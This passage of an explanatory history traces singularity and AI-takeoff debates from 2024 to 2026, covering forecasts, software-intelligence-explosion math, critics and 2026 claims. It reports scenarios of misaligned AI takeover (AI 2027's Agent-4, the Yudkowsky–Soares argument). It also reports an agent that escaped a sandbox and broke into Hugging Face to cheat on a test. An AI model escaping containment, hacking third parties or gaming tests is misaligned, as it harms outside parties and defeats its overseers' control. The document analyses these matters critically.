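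His confidence came from o1, a different kind of model that OpenAI had released in preview on 12 September, eleven days before his essay. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding chains that led to correct answers. On a qualifying examination for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's best earlier model. Its score kept rising as OpenAI gave it more time to reason, much as Aschenbrenner had expected three months before.

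OpenAI announced its successor, o3, on 20 December. The new model solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions of which earlier models had solved less than 2%. GPT-4o had scored 5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the programmer François Chollet had designed so that memorization would not help. On the same puzzles, o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used 172 times as much computing power. Chollet had long doubted that language models could adapt to new problems, and he called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase". He did not call o3 AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

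There were reasons to discount these scores somewhat. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI's public practice puzzles, and the highest score cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, compared with about five dollars for a person. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it solved about 10% of the FrontierMath problems, which was still several times the earlier record.

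The two models revived expectations because they offered a way around the shortage of text. A model can produce its own training data by working on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. In an online comment in January 2025, Gwern Branwen argued that the main use of a model like o1 was to generate training data for the next one, since every problem that o1 solves becomes an example for o3. This is a modest form of recursive self-improvement in which people still design the training. It works best where answers are easy to check, which includes much of the programming in AI research but not deciding which experiments are worth running.

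## 2025: "The Gentle Singularity", detailed scenarios and organised opposition

Altman put the word "singularity" back in the headlines two weeks after OpenAI announced o3. On 4 January 2025, he posted a six-word story on X, "near the singularity; unclear which side", as Fox Business reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025). In a second post, he said the story might be about the idea that we live in a computer simulation, or about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens.

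Altman sounded sure by June 2025, when he opened his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). Two months earlier, a small nonprofit had published a month-by-month account of how such a takeoff might go. By the end of October, tens of thousands of people had signed a demand to prohibit the superintelligence it was supposed to produce.

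### A takeoff that feels ordinary

Altman based his case on what people were already doing with AI. Some scientists told him they were two or three times as productive as before, and AI researchers were using AI to do AI research. He admitted that this was different from a system rewriting its own code without help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He described two other loops. In one, revenue from AI pays for more data centres, which run better AI. In the other, if people built the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots could mine the minerals and run the factories needed to make more robots.

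Altman expected daily life to change much less than this suggests. In the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. They would get used to each new thing AI could do and ask for more, just as they had gone from marvelling that it could write a good paragraph to wondering when it would write a novel. "The singularity happens bit by bit," he wrote, and exponential progress looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

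Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" gives older terms new meanings. Vinge's event horizon was a limit on prediction, but Altman wrote that we had crossed it and went on to predict robots for 2027 and cheap, abundant energy for the 2030s. Good's intelligence explosion begins when machines design machines better than people can. Altman applied the idea to people designing them faster with a machine's help, which engineers have done since they first used computers to lay out chips. His version of the singularity is closest to Kurzweil's, with smooth exponential growth that ends in a slow merger of people and machines.

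An exponential curve has no special moment, so the smooth curve Altman described cannot show that a takeoff has started. His description would have been just as true in 1975. A rising growth rate would be evidence of a takeoff, but he gave no figures for that. He also imagined AI doing a decade of research in a month, and few people would experience progress at 120 times the normal pace as gentle.

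Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported that people argued heatedly about the essay on social media, and took "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which applies Vinge's term to Good's idea. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts, then accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) said nearly 600,000 people had read the essay and summed it up as claiming that AI is "all upside". This is a little unfair, since Altman wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away and that developers must first solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably act on what people want. Mowshowitz's complaint is harder to answer, because Altman gave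 no reason to think developers would solve that problem in time.

His short-range predictions have held up well. He expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, and they did, most clearly in mathematics. Life has also continued to feel normal so far, as he predicted, though we would expect that with or without a takeoff under way.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) told a similar story with dates, numbers and a much worse ending. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and in 2021 he had written a shorter scenario that correctly predicted step-by-step reasoning in language models and limits on chip exports. Eli Lifland was a forecaster with an excellent record. Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it readable. Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published it on 3 April 2025, and by its own count almost a million people visited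 the website within a few weeks. Vice President J. D. Vance said in an interview that he had read it.

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. The scenario expresses this speedup as a multiplier, where 1.5 means that OpenBrain's researchers improve algorithms as much in one week with AI as they would in a week and a half without it.

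| Date in the scenario | State of OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-defined coding problems but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 runs experiments almost as well as the best engineers, but chooses them only as well as a weaker OpenBrain scientist | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is better and faster than any human programmer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies do most of the research | 10 |
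| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person | 50 |

In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as normal because the work has to wait for experiments to finish. The scenario's multipliers exclude gains from buying more chips, which had supplied about half of AI progress. Those gains continue at their normal rate, so tenfold progress in algorithms means roughly fivefold progress overall.

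In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and after that neither China nor the United States dares to slow down. OpenBrain rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks during training but can check its honesty only in a few narrow areas, and the system develops goals that differ from the company's. In one ending, the company races ahead and has superintelligence by December 2027, and the superintelligence later kills everyone. In the other, the people in charge slow down and keep control.

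The writers wrote each period as a continuation of the one before, then threw away the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. For the period up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. For 2027, they relied on guesses about how much AI would speed up its own development.

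For each step, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimated how many years human researchers would need on their own, then divided by how many times faster AI would make the research. It estimated that humans alone would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human AI researcher to one that is vastly better. At 25 times human speed, that takes nine months. If the speedup also rises to 250 times along the way, in equal proportional steps, it takes under four months, about as long as in AI 2027's story. But the 80% range for the 19 years ran from 2.3 years to 380, so with the same rising speedup the step could take anywhere from two weeks to six years. For the next step, to superintelligence, the range for humans alone ran from 2.4 years to a million. These estimates can show that a fast takeoff is consistent with the forecasters' beliefs, but they are little help to anyone else in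 judging how likely it is.

### The critics, and the dates that moved

Two of the best-known critics of language models dismissed the exercise. Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction" and Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Yoshua Bengio recommended it as a way to notice important questions.

More useful criticism came from people who examined the model. One of them went through the code and objected to a curve that the forecasters used for the length of task AI could complete. In many of their simulations, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the times add up to

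4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40 months

and the length becomes infinite after 40 months whether AI starts with tasks of one minute or one hour. The assumption therefore does most of the work, and the measurements of real AI systems do very little. The forecasters had a reason for it, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has in effect an infinite score. This makes it reasonable to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but gives no reason to expect it by 2028. They accepted several of the criticisms, including that a graph they had circulated did not show a typical run of their own model. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* carries a note from May 2025 saying that corrections had lengthened Lifland's timelines noticeably but not greatly.

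*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a forum post, raised the same objection about bottlenecks that Thorstad had made a year earlier. If 2% of the work cannot be sped up, the whole cannot go more than 50 times faster, the multiplier the scenario reaches in September 2027. A multiplier of 250 requires that share to be under 0.4%. A reply in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* pointed out that the milestones already allow for this, because an AI counts as a superhuman researcher only when it beats people at every part of the job, including the slowest. This answers the objection by definition, but it also makes each milestone much harder to reach, and some readers had not realised how much the definitions covered.

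The year in the title caused the most confusion. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, which they defined as AI at least as good as top experts at almost all mental work. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, were later because they also allowed for delays of decades. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

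The forecasters' medians then moved later, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old model did. Most of the change came from better modelling of how much partly automated research speeds up progress, rather than from new events. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The forecasters complained that journalists were exaggerating the change by comparing an old most-likely year with a new median. They were right, though naming the project after its most likely year had encouraged the mistake.

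In 2026, forecasts for AGI moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because programming agents had improved faster than expected. In November, after an outside estimate that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's progress, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace every human AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

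Forecasts that move by years in both directions within twenty months cannot support much confidence in any one year. But *AI 2027* also made dated predictions that people could check, and its authors graded them in public. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On a standard test of fixing software bugs, the best model in mid-2025 scored 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and an independent tracker that splits the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses put it at about 70%.

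The scenario's political predictions were less accurate than its technological ones. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would be merging its AI companies into one national project, which had not happened. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review judged the scenario largely right about programming, hacking, revenue and data centres, but far off about the effects on society. These assessments cover only the part of the scenario that extended existing trends. The intelligence explosion it predicts is still in the future, so nobody can assess that part yet.

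### Does automated AI research feed on itself?

The takeoff in the scenario speeds up because each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. The main technical argument of 2025 was about whether this would happen, and Forethought, a research group in Oxford, did much to clarify it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed, so that better software was the only source of progress. They called acceleration under these conditions a software intelligence explosion.

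The answer depends on the ratio r from Aschenbrenner's argument. Here, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far). If quality doubles twice while cumulative effort doubles once, r is 2. Quality includes both more efficient ways of getting the same result and new abilities, as far as anyone can measure them.

To double quality once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But if AI does the work, each doubling of quality also doubles the amount of research done per month. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

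time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last

When r is 2, the factor is 2^(−1/2), or 0.71, and progress speeds up. When r is 0.5, the factor is 2, and progress slows down even though machines do all the research and keep getting better at it. When r is 1, the extra work and the extra speed cancel, so the pace stays constant. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, and over that many doublings small differences in r have very large effects. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

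| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the last | 256 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 10 months |

Eth and Davidson estimated r from measures of software progress and research effort. They measured progress by collecting studies of how quickly the computing needed for a fixed result had fallen. For training language models, it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The cost of running the models had halved about every four months, partly because of cheaper hardware. They settled on a halving time of six months for both. They measured effort by the number of human researchers, which had grown more slowly, and concluded that r was probably above 1.

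Published estimates of r differ. Epoch AI's work on other kinds of software put it at about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for chess programs. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6, about 0.6 times as long. They also assumed that software has a physical limit, so the burst of progress would end even if r were high. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in under a year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten at about 20%.

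All these estimates share a weakness with Aschenbrenner's: some of the progress may have come from the extra chips that AI companies were buying for experiments. In the extreme case, if a company added a million automated researchers but kept the same data centre, they would all be waiting for computing time to run their experiments.

Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms reduce the wait for computing. If an experiment needs half as much computing as it did last year, the same chips can run twice as many. This works as long as researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If an idea can be tested only in a model about as large as the best existing one, and such models keep growing, the gain disappears. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how readily the companies substituted chips for staff as relative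 prices changed. Their basic calculation gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which means that each can easily replace the other and a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest experiments, the elasticity fell to about zero, which means that the shortage would stop it. Data from four companies were not enough to show which calculation was right.

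A second obstacle is that developers must train a new model before they can use most improvements, and training can take months. Eth and Davidson thought more efficient training would shorten these runs. The AI Futures Project had left the delay out of its forecasting model, and adding it in August 2026 lowered the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs.

By then the project had shifted its focus from programming to what it called research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running and learn from them. More code adds little when chips are scarce, but better judgement gets more out of each experiment, so it seems the most promising way around the shortage. In the project's simulations, it sometimes led from full research automation to superintelligence within months, but sometimes the intelligence explosion stalled until more chips arrived.

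Evidence from 2026 has weakened only the strongest form of the bottleneck argument, which holds that more machine labour does not help when chips are limited. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI and that this was speeding up its work, although it had not reached full recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing, and people still directed the research. Nobody has yet measured r with a fixed supply of chips and without human direction.

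### AI as normal technology

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", the most influential alternative to it. By "normal" they meant that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades while people and institutions stayed in charge.

"AI as Normal Technology" argued that a better model changes little until someone builds a useful product on it and organisations reorganise to use the product, and that each stage can only happen so fast. Factories gained little from electricity for about forty years, because owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, with good reason.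 One company sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but turned out to miss two thirds of cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines will overtake humans. They wrote that what matters is the power to change the world, which people have always gained through tools. They expected human work to consist increasingly of directing and checking AI. Because nobody could know which dangers would appear, they argued that governments should make society more resilient and avoid restricting AI to a few companies, which would create single points of failure.

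Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption has held up well. The scenario's worst errors were about society, as their account would have led readers to expect. But the account is a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion, because AI companies are the first users of their own models. They can test a change to their research methods the same afternoon, without waiting for a hospital to approve it or a factory to be rebuilt. Progress inside a laboratory can therefore run far ahead of progress outside it, and in 2026 it apparently did. Whether the gap can become dangerous depends on the dispute about r and chips, on which the slow spread of electric motors provides little evidence.

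In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues to find out where they agreed. Both sides accepted that AI was a normal technology so far, and that an AI able to do everything the scenario described would not be a normal technology if somebody built it soon. They still disagreed, mainly about whether anyone would build such an AI soon.

### GPT-5 disappoints

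OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, seemed for a while to favour the sceptics. Altman compared using the model to talking with an expert with a doctorate in any subject. The launch presentation included a bar chart in which the bar for 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%. GPT-5 was supposed to send each question to either a quick model or a slower reasoning model, but the switch failed on the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Many users wanted GPT-4o back, some because they had grown attached to it, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Marcus called the new model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

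People had expected GPT-5 to be another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The jump from GPT-4 was large, but users had already seen most of it in o1 and o3, and they compared GPT-5 with the model they had used the week before. Companies that release something every few months will seldom impress people with a single release. Altman had made roughly this point in June, when he wrote about wonders becoming routine.

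The disappointment had some basis, since the best programming test scores that summer were below what Kokotajlo and his colleagues had predicted. But it was poor evidence that progress had stopped, because METR's measurements of task length put GPT-5 on the existing upward trend, and the following year's models went far beyond it. In the same month, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029 after a conversation with another forecaster, which now looks like a move in the wrong direction.

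### The book and the call for a prohibition

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. They meant the title literally, provided the superintelligence is built with anything like present methods and understanding.

The book supplies much of the argument missing from Yudkowsky's TIME article. Engineers grow a modern AI rather than writing it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will pursue afterwards. Natural selection similarly gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar contains energy, but once we were clever enough, we invented sweeteners with no energy in them. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise pursue something that only resembled helpfulness during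 training. With enough power, it would use the world's matter and energy for that purpose, and humans would be an obstacle.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated how a superintelligence might win with a long story about one called Sable, but they did not claim to know how it would happen. They thought the winner was easier to predict than the moves, as in a chess game against Deep Blue. They gave no date. They proposed an international treaty that would bar anyone from running more than eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring. As a last resort, countries would destroy data centres that broke the rules.

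The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, thought the risk was serious but found the book's argument for near-certainty weak. He argued that developers, unlike evolution, can test a model's goals, retrain it and test it again many times before it becomes dangerous. He also thought that the book's argument depended on a sudden leap in ability, and that an AI could have somewhat wrong goals without wanting everyone dead. This is the best objection to the book, and its strength depends on the speed of the takeoff. Developers can learn from the first failures if they have years between a slightly dangerous AI and an overwhelming one, but they may not be able to if r is high and they have only months.

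The results of 2026 make the book harder to dismiss, although they do not confirm its main claim, which only a superintelligence could test. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued against Yudkowsky for years that takeoff would be slow. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz also found plenty of sceptics, but Christiano, a prominent defender of gradual progress, was now asking for much the same first step as Yudkowsky.

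On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement that anyone could sign, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The number of signatures eventually passed 100,000. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, although all three had signed the 2023 one-sentence statement about extinction, which committed them to no action.

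Opponents said the condition was impossible to meet because scientists could hardly agree that a machine was safe before anyone had built it. Regulators demand evidence of safety before a new reactor or drug goes into use, but they rely on established physics or on trials that begin with small doses. Nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence. Supporters would answer that this is the reason for a prohibition. The statement also gave no way to tell when a company had moved from ordinary AI development to the forbidden kind. That mattered less in 2025 than it does when the same models write software, do mathematics and help build their successors.

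No government adopted the prohibition, and the companies kept developing AI. But the danger it was meant to prevent no longer looks remote. When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast back to 2027, they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and warned that China could probably steal the recipe for an automated researcher soon after an American company trained one.

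## 2026: technology leaders say the Singularity has begun

In January 2026 Elon Musk said on X that the Singularity had begun. By the end of the year Sam Altman, the founders of the payments company Stripe and a co-founder of Anthropic had said the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said it was close. They meant several different things by the word, but they could point to results achieved since Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, including agents that finished days of programming work and AI proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. From the summer of 2026 on, several of them also asked for limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

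### Musk in January, and a social network for bots

Musk posted "We have entered the Singularity" on 4 January, a year to the day after Altman's six-word story. He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who said he had done more personal programming projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Musk also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity".

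On *Moonshots*, the podcast of Singularity University co-founder Peter Diamandis, Musk described the Singularity as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", according to the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026). Musk, whose AI company xAI had just raised $20 billion, said AI was already growing exponentially through better algorithms, chips and data, and that an age of extraordinary abundance would follow.

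In 2023 Musk had equated the Singularity with the arrival of AGI. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, found that in 2024 he had predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when 2025 passed without it. So when he announced the Singularity, he was still waiting for AGI.

At the end of January, Musk found a new sign of the Singularity in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Most of its members ran on Moltbot, a program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer and accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that bots on the site exchanged advice on automating Android phones, one complained about its human, and another claimed to have a sister. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "takeoff-adjacent". Musk replied on 31 January that it was "just the very early stages of the singularity", and added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the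 Sun's power. He was right about the power, since the share is about one part in twenty trillion, but it has no bearing on whether the bots were improving themselves.

Some observers saw Moltbook as a society of machines organising itself without people, but the posts were not evidence of this, because a model trained on human forums will write like a forum user when placed on one. The bots also had owners who could tell them what to post, and the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents. None of the bots was designing a better model. Moltbook did show that thousands of people had given an AI agent free access to their computers, which few would have done a year earlier.

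### Software agents and famous theorems

Holz's Christmas projects were typical of what programmers noticed first. In March 2025, the best models could complete tasks that took skilled humans about an hour, by METR's measure. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. The amount of code is a crude measure of progress, but people who had watched an agent do their week's work could see without a benchmark that something had changed.

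Outsiders could not easily judge such reports and had good reason to discount what AI companies said about themselves, but they could check a mathematical proof. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

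By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture for three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Another polynomial map undoes this one by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The original map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, any polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map. A counterexample is a polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant but which sends two different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

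A computer can check both properties almost at once, but there are far too many candidate polynomials to try in turn. In a July post, "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", the widely admired mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A sceptic therefore could not object that only the company had checked the result, or that the machine had merely searched faster than people can.

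On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of water and air, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This would be a singularity in the original mathematical sense. The computer-checked proof shows that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's September report, "Why would you ruin your career?"

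The report's title came from a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and said OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denied having seen it. The dispute affects how much of the September idea can be credited to the AI, but not whether the theorem is true. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive help from AI, in which the flow blows up without any outside force.

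In early October, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model online. The papers addressed more than 370 open problems, according to Kahn's (2026) Fortune article *Welcome to the singularity*. Mathematicians were badly shaken. Some grieved for the discoveries that people would now never make and questioned the point of continuing their work. Others saw plenty left to do, since working through the proofs and understanding them would take months or perhaps years.

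Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who once wrote *The Singularity Is Far*, called his October post about these events "The Mathocalypse". One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson's readers that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

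In November came a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out along the number line at a rate that a smooth formula predicts. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's count of the primes up to a large number x is never wrong by more than

√x · ln x / (8π)

There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula's estimate can be off by at most 1.1 million. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, so the proof established all of them. The hypothesis was also the example Sébastien Bubeck chose in 2023 when he wondered what future models might prove.

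Mathematicians were better witnesses to this than anyone the AI companies employed. The models could not have copied the answers from their training data, because nobody had found them before. A proof's correctness also doesn't depend on who produced it, and a program such as Lean can check it. Most mathematicians had nothing to gain by praising OpenAI, and some were accusing it of taking credit for other people's work. They said that their field had changed overnight, although saying so was against their own interests.

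Their testimony is about mathematics, though, which suits AI unusually well because a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from every checked answer without waiting for lab work such as growing cell cultures. In December, an interviewer asked Altman what 2027 would bring in biology and medicine. He said he expected great progress but had no strong intuition about how much the physical world would slow it down.

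### From a podcast to the IMF

"We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. He said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch without being serious, and he thought it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". ABC7's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself.

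Altman's own account was looser. According to *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, a Chinese summary of the interview by 茄子 (2026), he described a wild exponential curve with no single point of take-off, but also a decisive period in which the curve could still go in very different directions. The first claim has the same problem as his 2025 essay, because a curve with no take-off point gives no reason to say the Singularity began in July 2026 rather than in any other month.

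The interview came out a few days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep software off the internet, during a test. The agent then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about this and other advances. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the analyst Brian Jackson objected that the AI had not set its own goals or kept itself running. It was pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI could still switch it off.

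Jackson was right about the incident, but a perfectly obedient machine could still set off the intelligence explosion Good described. The break-in is evidence about how well companies control their agents, but it provides little evidence about whether those agents are speeding up AI research.

Hassabis said, more cautiously, that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Axios quoted the remark in August, and Kahn traces it to a Stanford University podcast. Around then, Hassabis was giving up the daily management of Google DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist and concentrate on the future of AGI. Google's previous chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a company that planned to automate machine-learning research and to try its system first on its own AI. These moves are decent evidence of what they believed, since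 they were staking their careers on it, though people have staked careers on mistaken forecasts before.

On 19 August the card payments company Stripe told its investors that it was buying OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' requests to different AI models. The letter was signed by Stripe's founders, the brothers Patrick and John Collison, and a third executive. Under the heading "The singularity", Stripe (2026) wrote, "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". The executives called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked, and explained that they were using it not as a prophecy but to describe a large bend in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people were founding companies.

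Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made the letter public the same day, but the idea was not new inside Stripe. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison recalled on stage that he had opened the company's spring conference by proclaiming "day 119 of the singularity". Counting from 1 January, that was 29 April. The phrase sounds like a running joke that had become a planning assumption, and the "we decided" in the letter has some of the same tone. The joking tone was gone when Fortune quoted the sentence in November. Kahn wrote that the Collisons had announced that "the world had entered the singularity".

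Critics mocked the claim. TechSpot (2026) wrote that people were not yet worshipping machine overlords, so Stripe was presumably using another definition. The newsletter piece *the silicon god delusion* recalled a time when a chief executive who talked like this would "bring the priest and the doctor running over the fields", and complained of woolly notions stated as axioms. The complaint about woolly notions is the stronger criticism. The Collisons had found a real change in their figures, but "singularity" is an odd word for a boom in new companies, and they gave no reason for using it. Perhaps the closest they came was a remark near the end that the world was becoming harder to predict, which they used to explain why Stripe would be better off staying private.

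Jack Clark made the fullest case that the Singularity had begun. A former technology journalist, he worked at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic, and he still writes *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter on AI research. In May, *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) contained his Oxford lecture about how to live with AI's success and a short story that imagined a good singularity. On 17 October he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture to economists, bankers and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he told them. He believed that "this year we have gained convincing evidence that it has now begun".

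Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, used "the Singularity" to mean AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He agreed with sceptics that ideas have been getting harder to find, but argued that AI could reverse this. He wrote that AI had already changed programming, and that in 2026 it had begun to work at the frontier of science, on Navier–Stokes, the Jacobian conjecture and several of Erdős's problems, as well as designing viruses and drugs and running laboratory equipment remotely. He was most impressed that nearly all of this came from the same kind of model, so an advance in one field should carry over to others.

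The theorems among Clark's examples had been proved, but the drugs were still in trials, where most drugs fail. He called these the "first signs" that AI "may be capable" of frontier science, a much weaker claim than "the singularity is here". He also quoted Vinge's line about "greater-than-human intelligence" driving progress, but then gave a definition that doesn't require the intelligence to be greater than human as long as progress is fast. In the newsletter, Clark acknowledged that he was both a narrator of what was happening in AI and one of the people making it happen.

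### Altman in December, and what each speaker meant

On 6 December Altman appeared on *The a16z Show*, the podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman agreed with people in San Francisco that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He expected the next generation of models, given enough computing power, to invent things that no one could invent before. These might be new chips, or perhaps space elevators and tiny robots.

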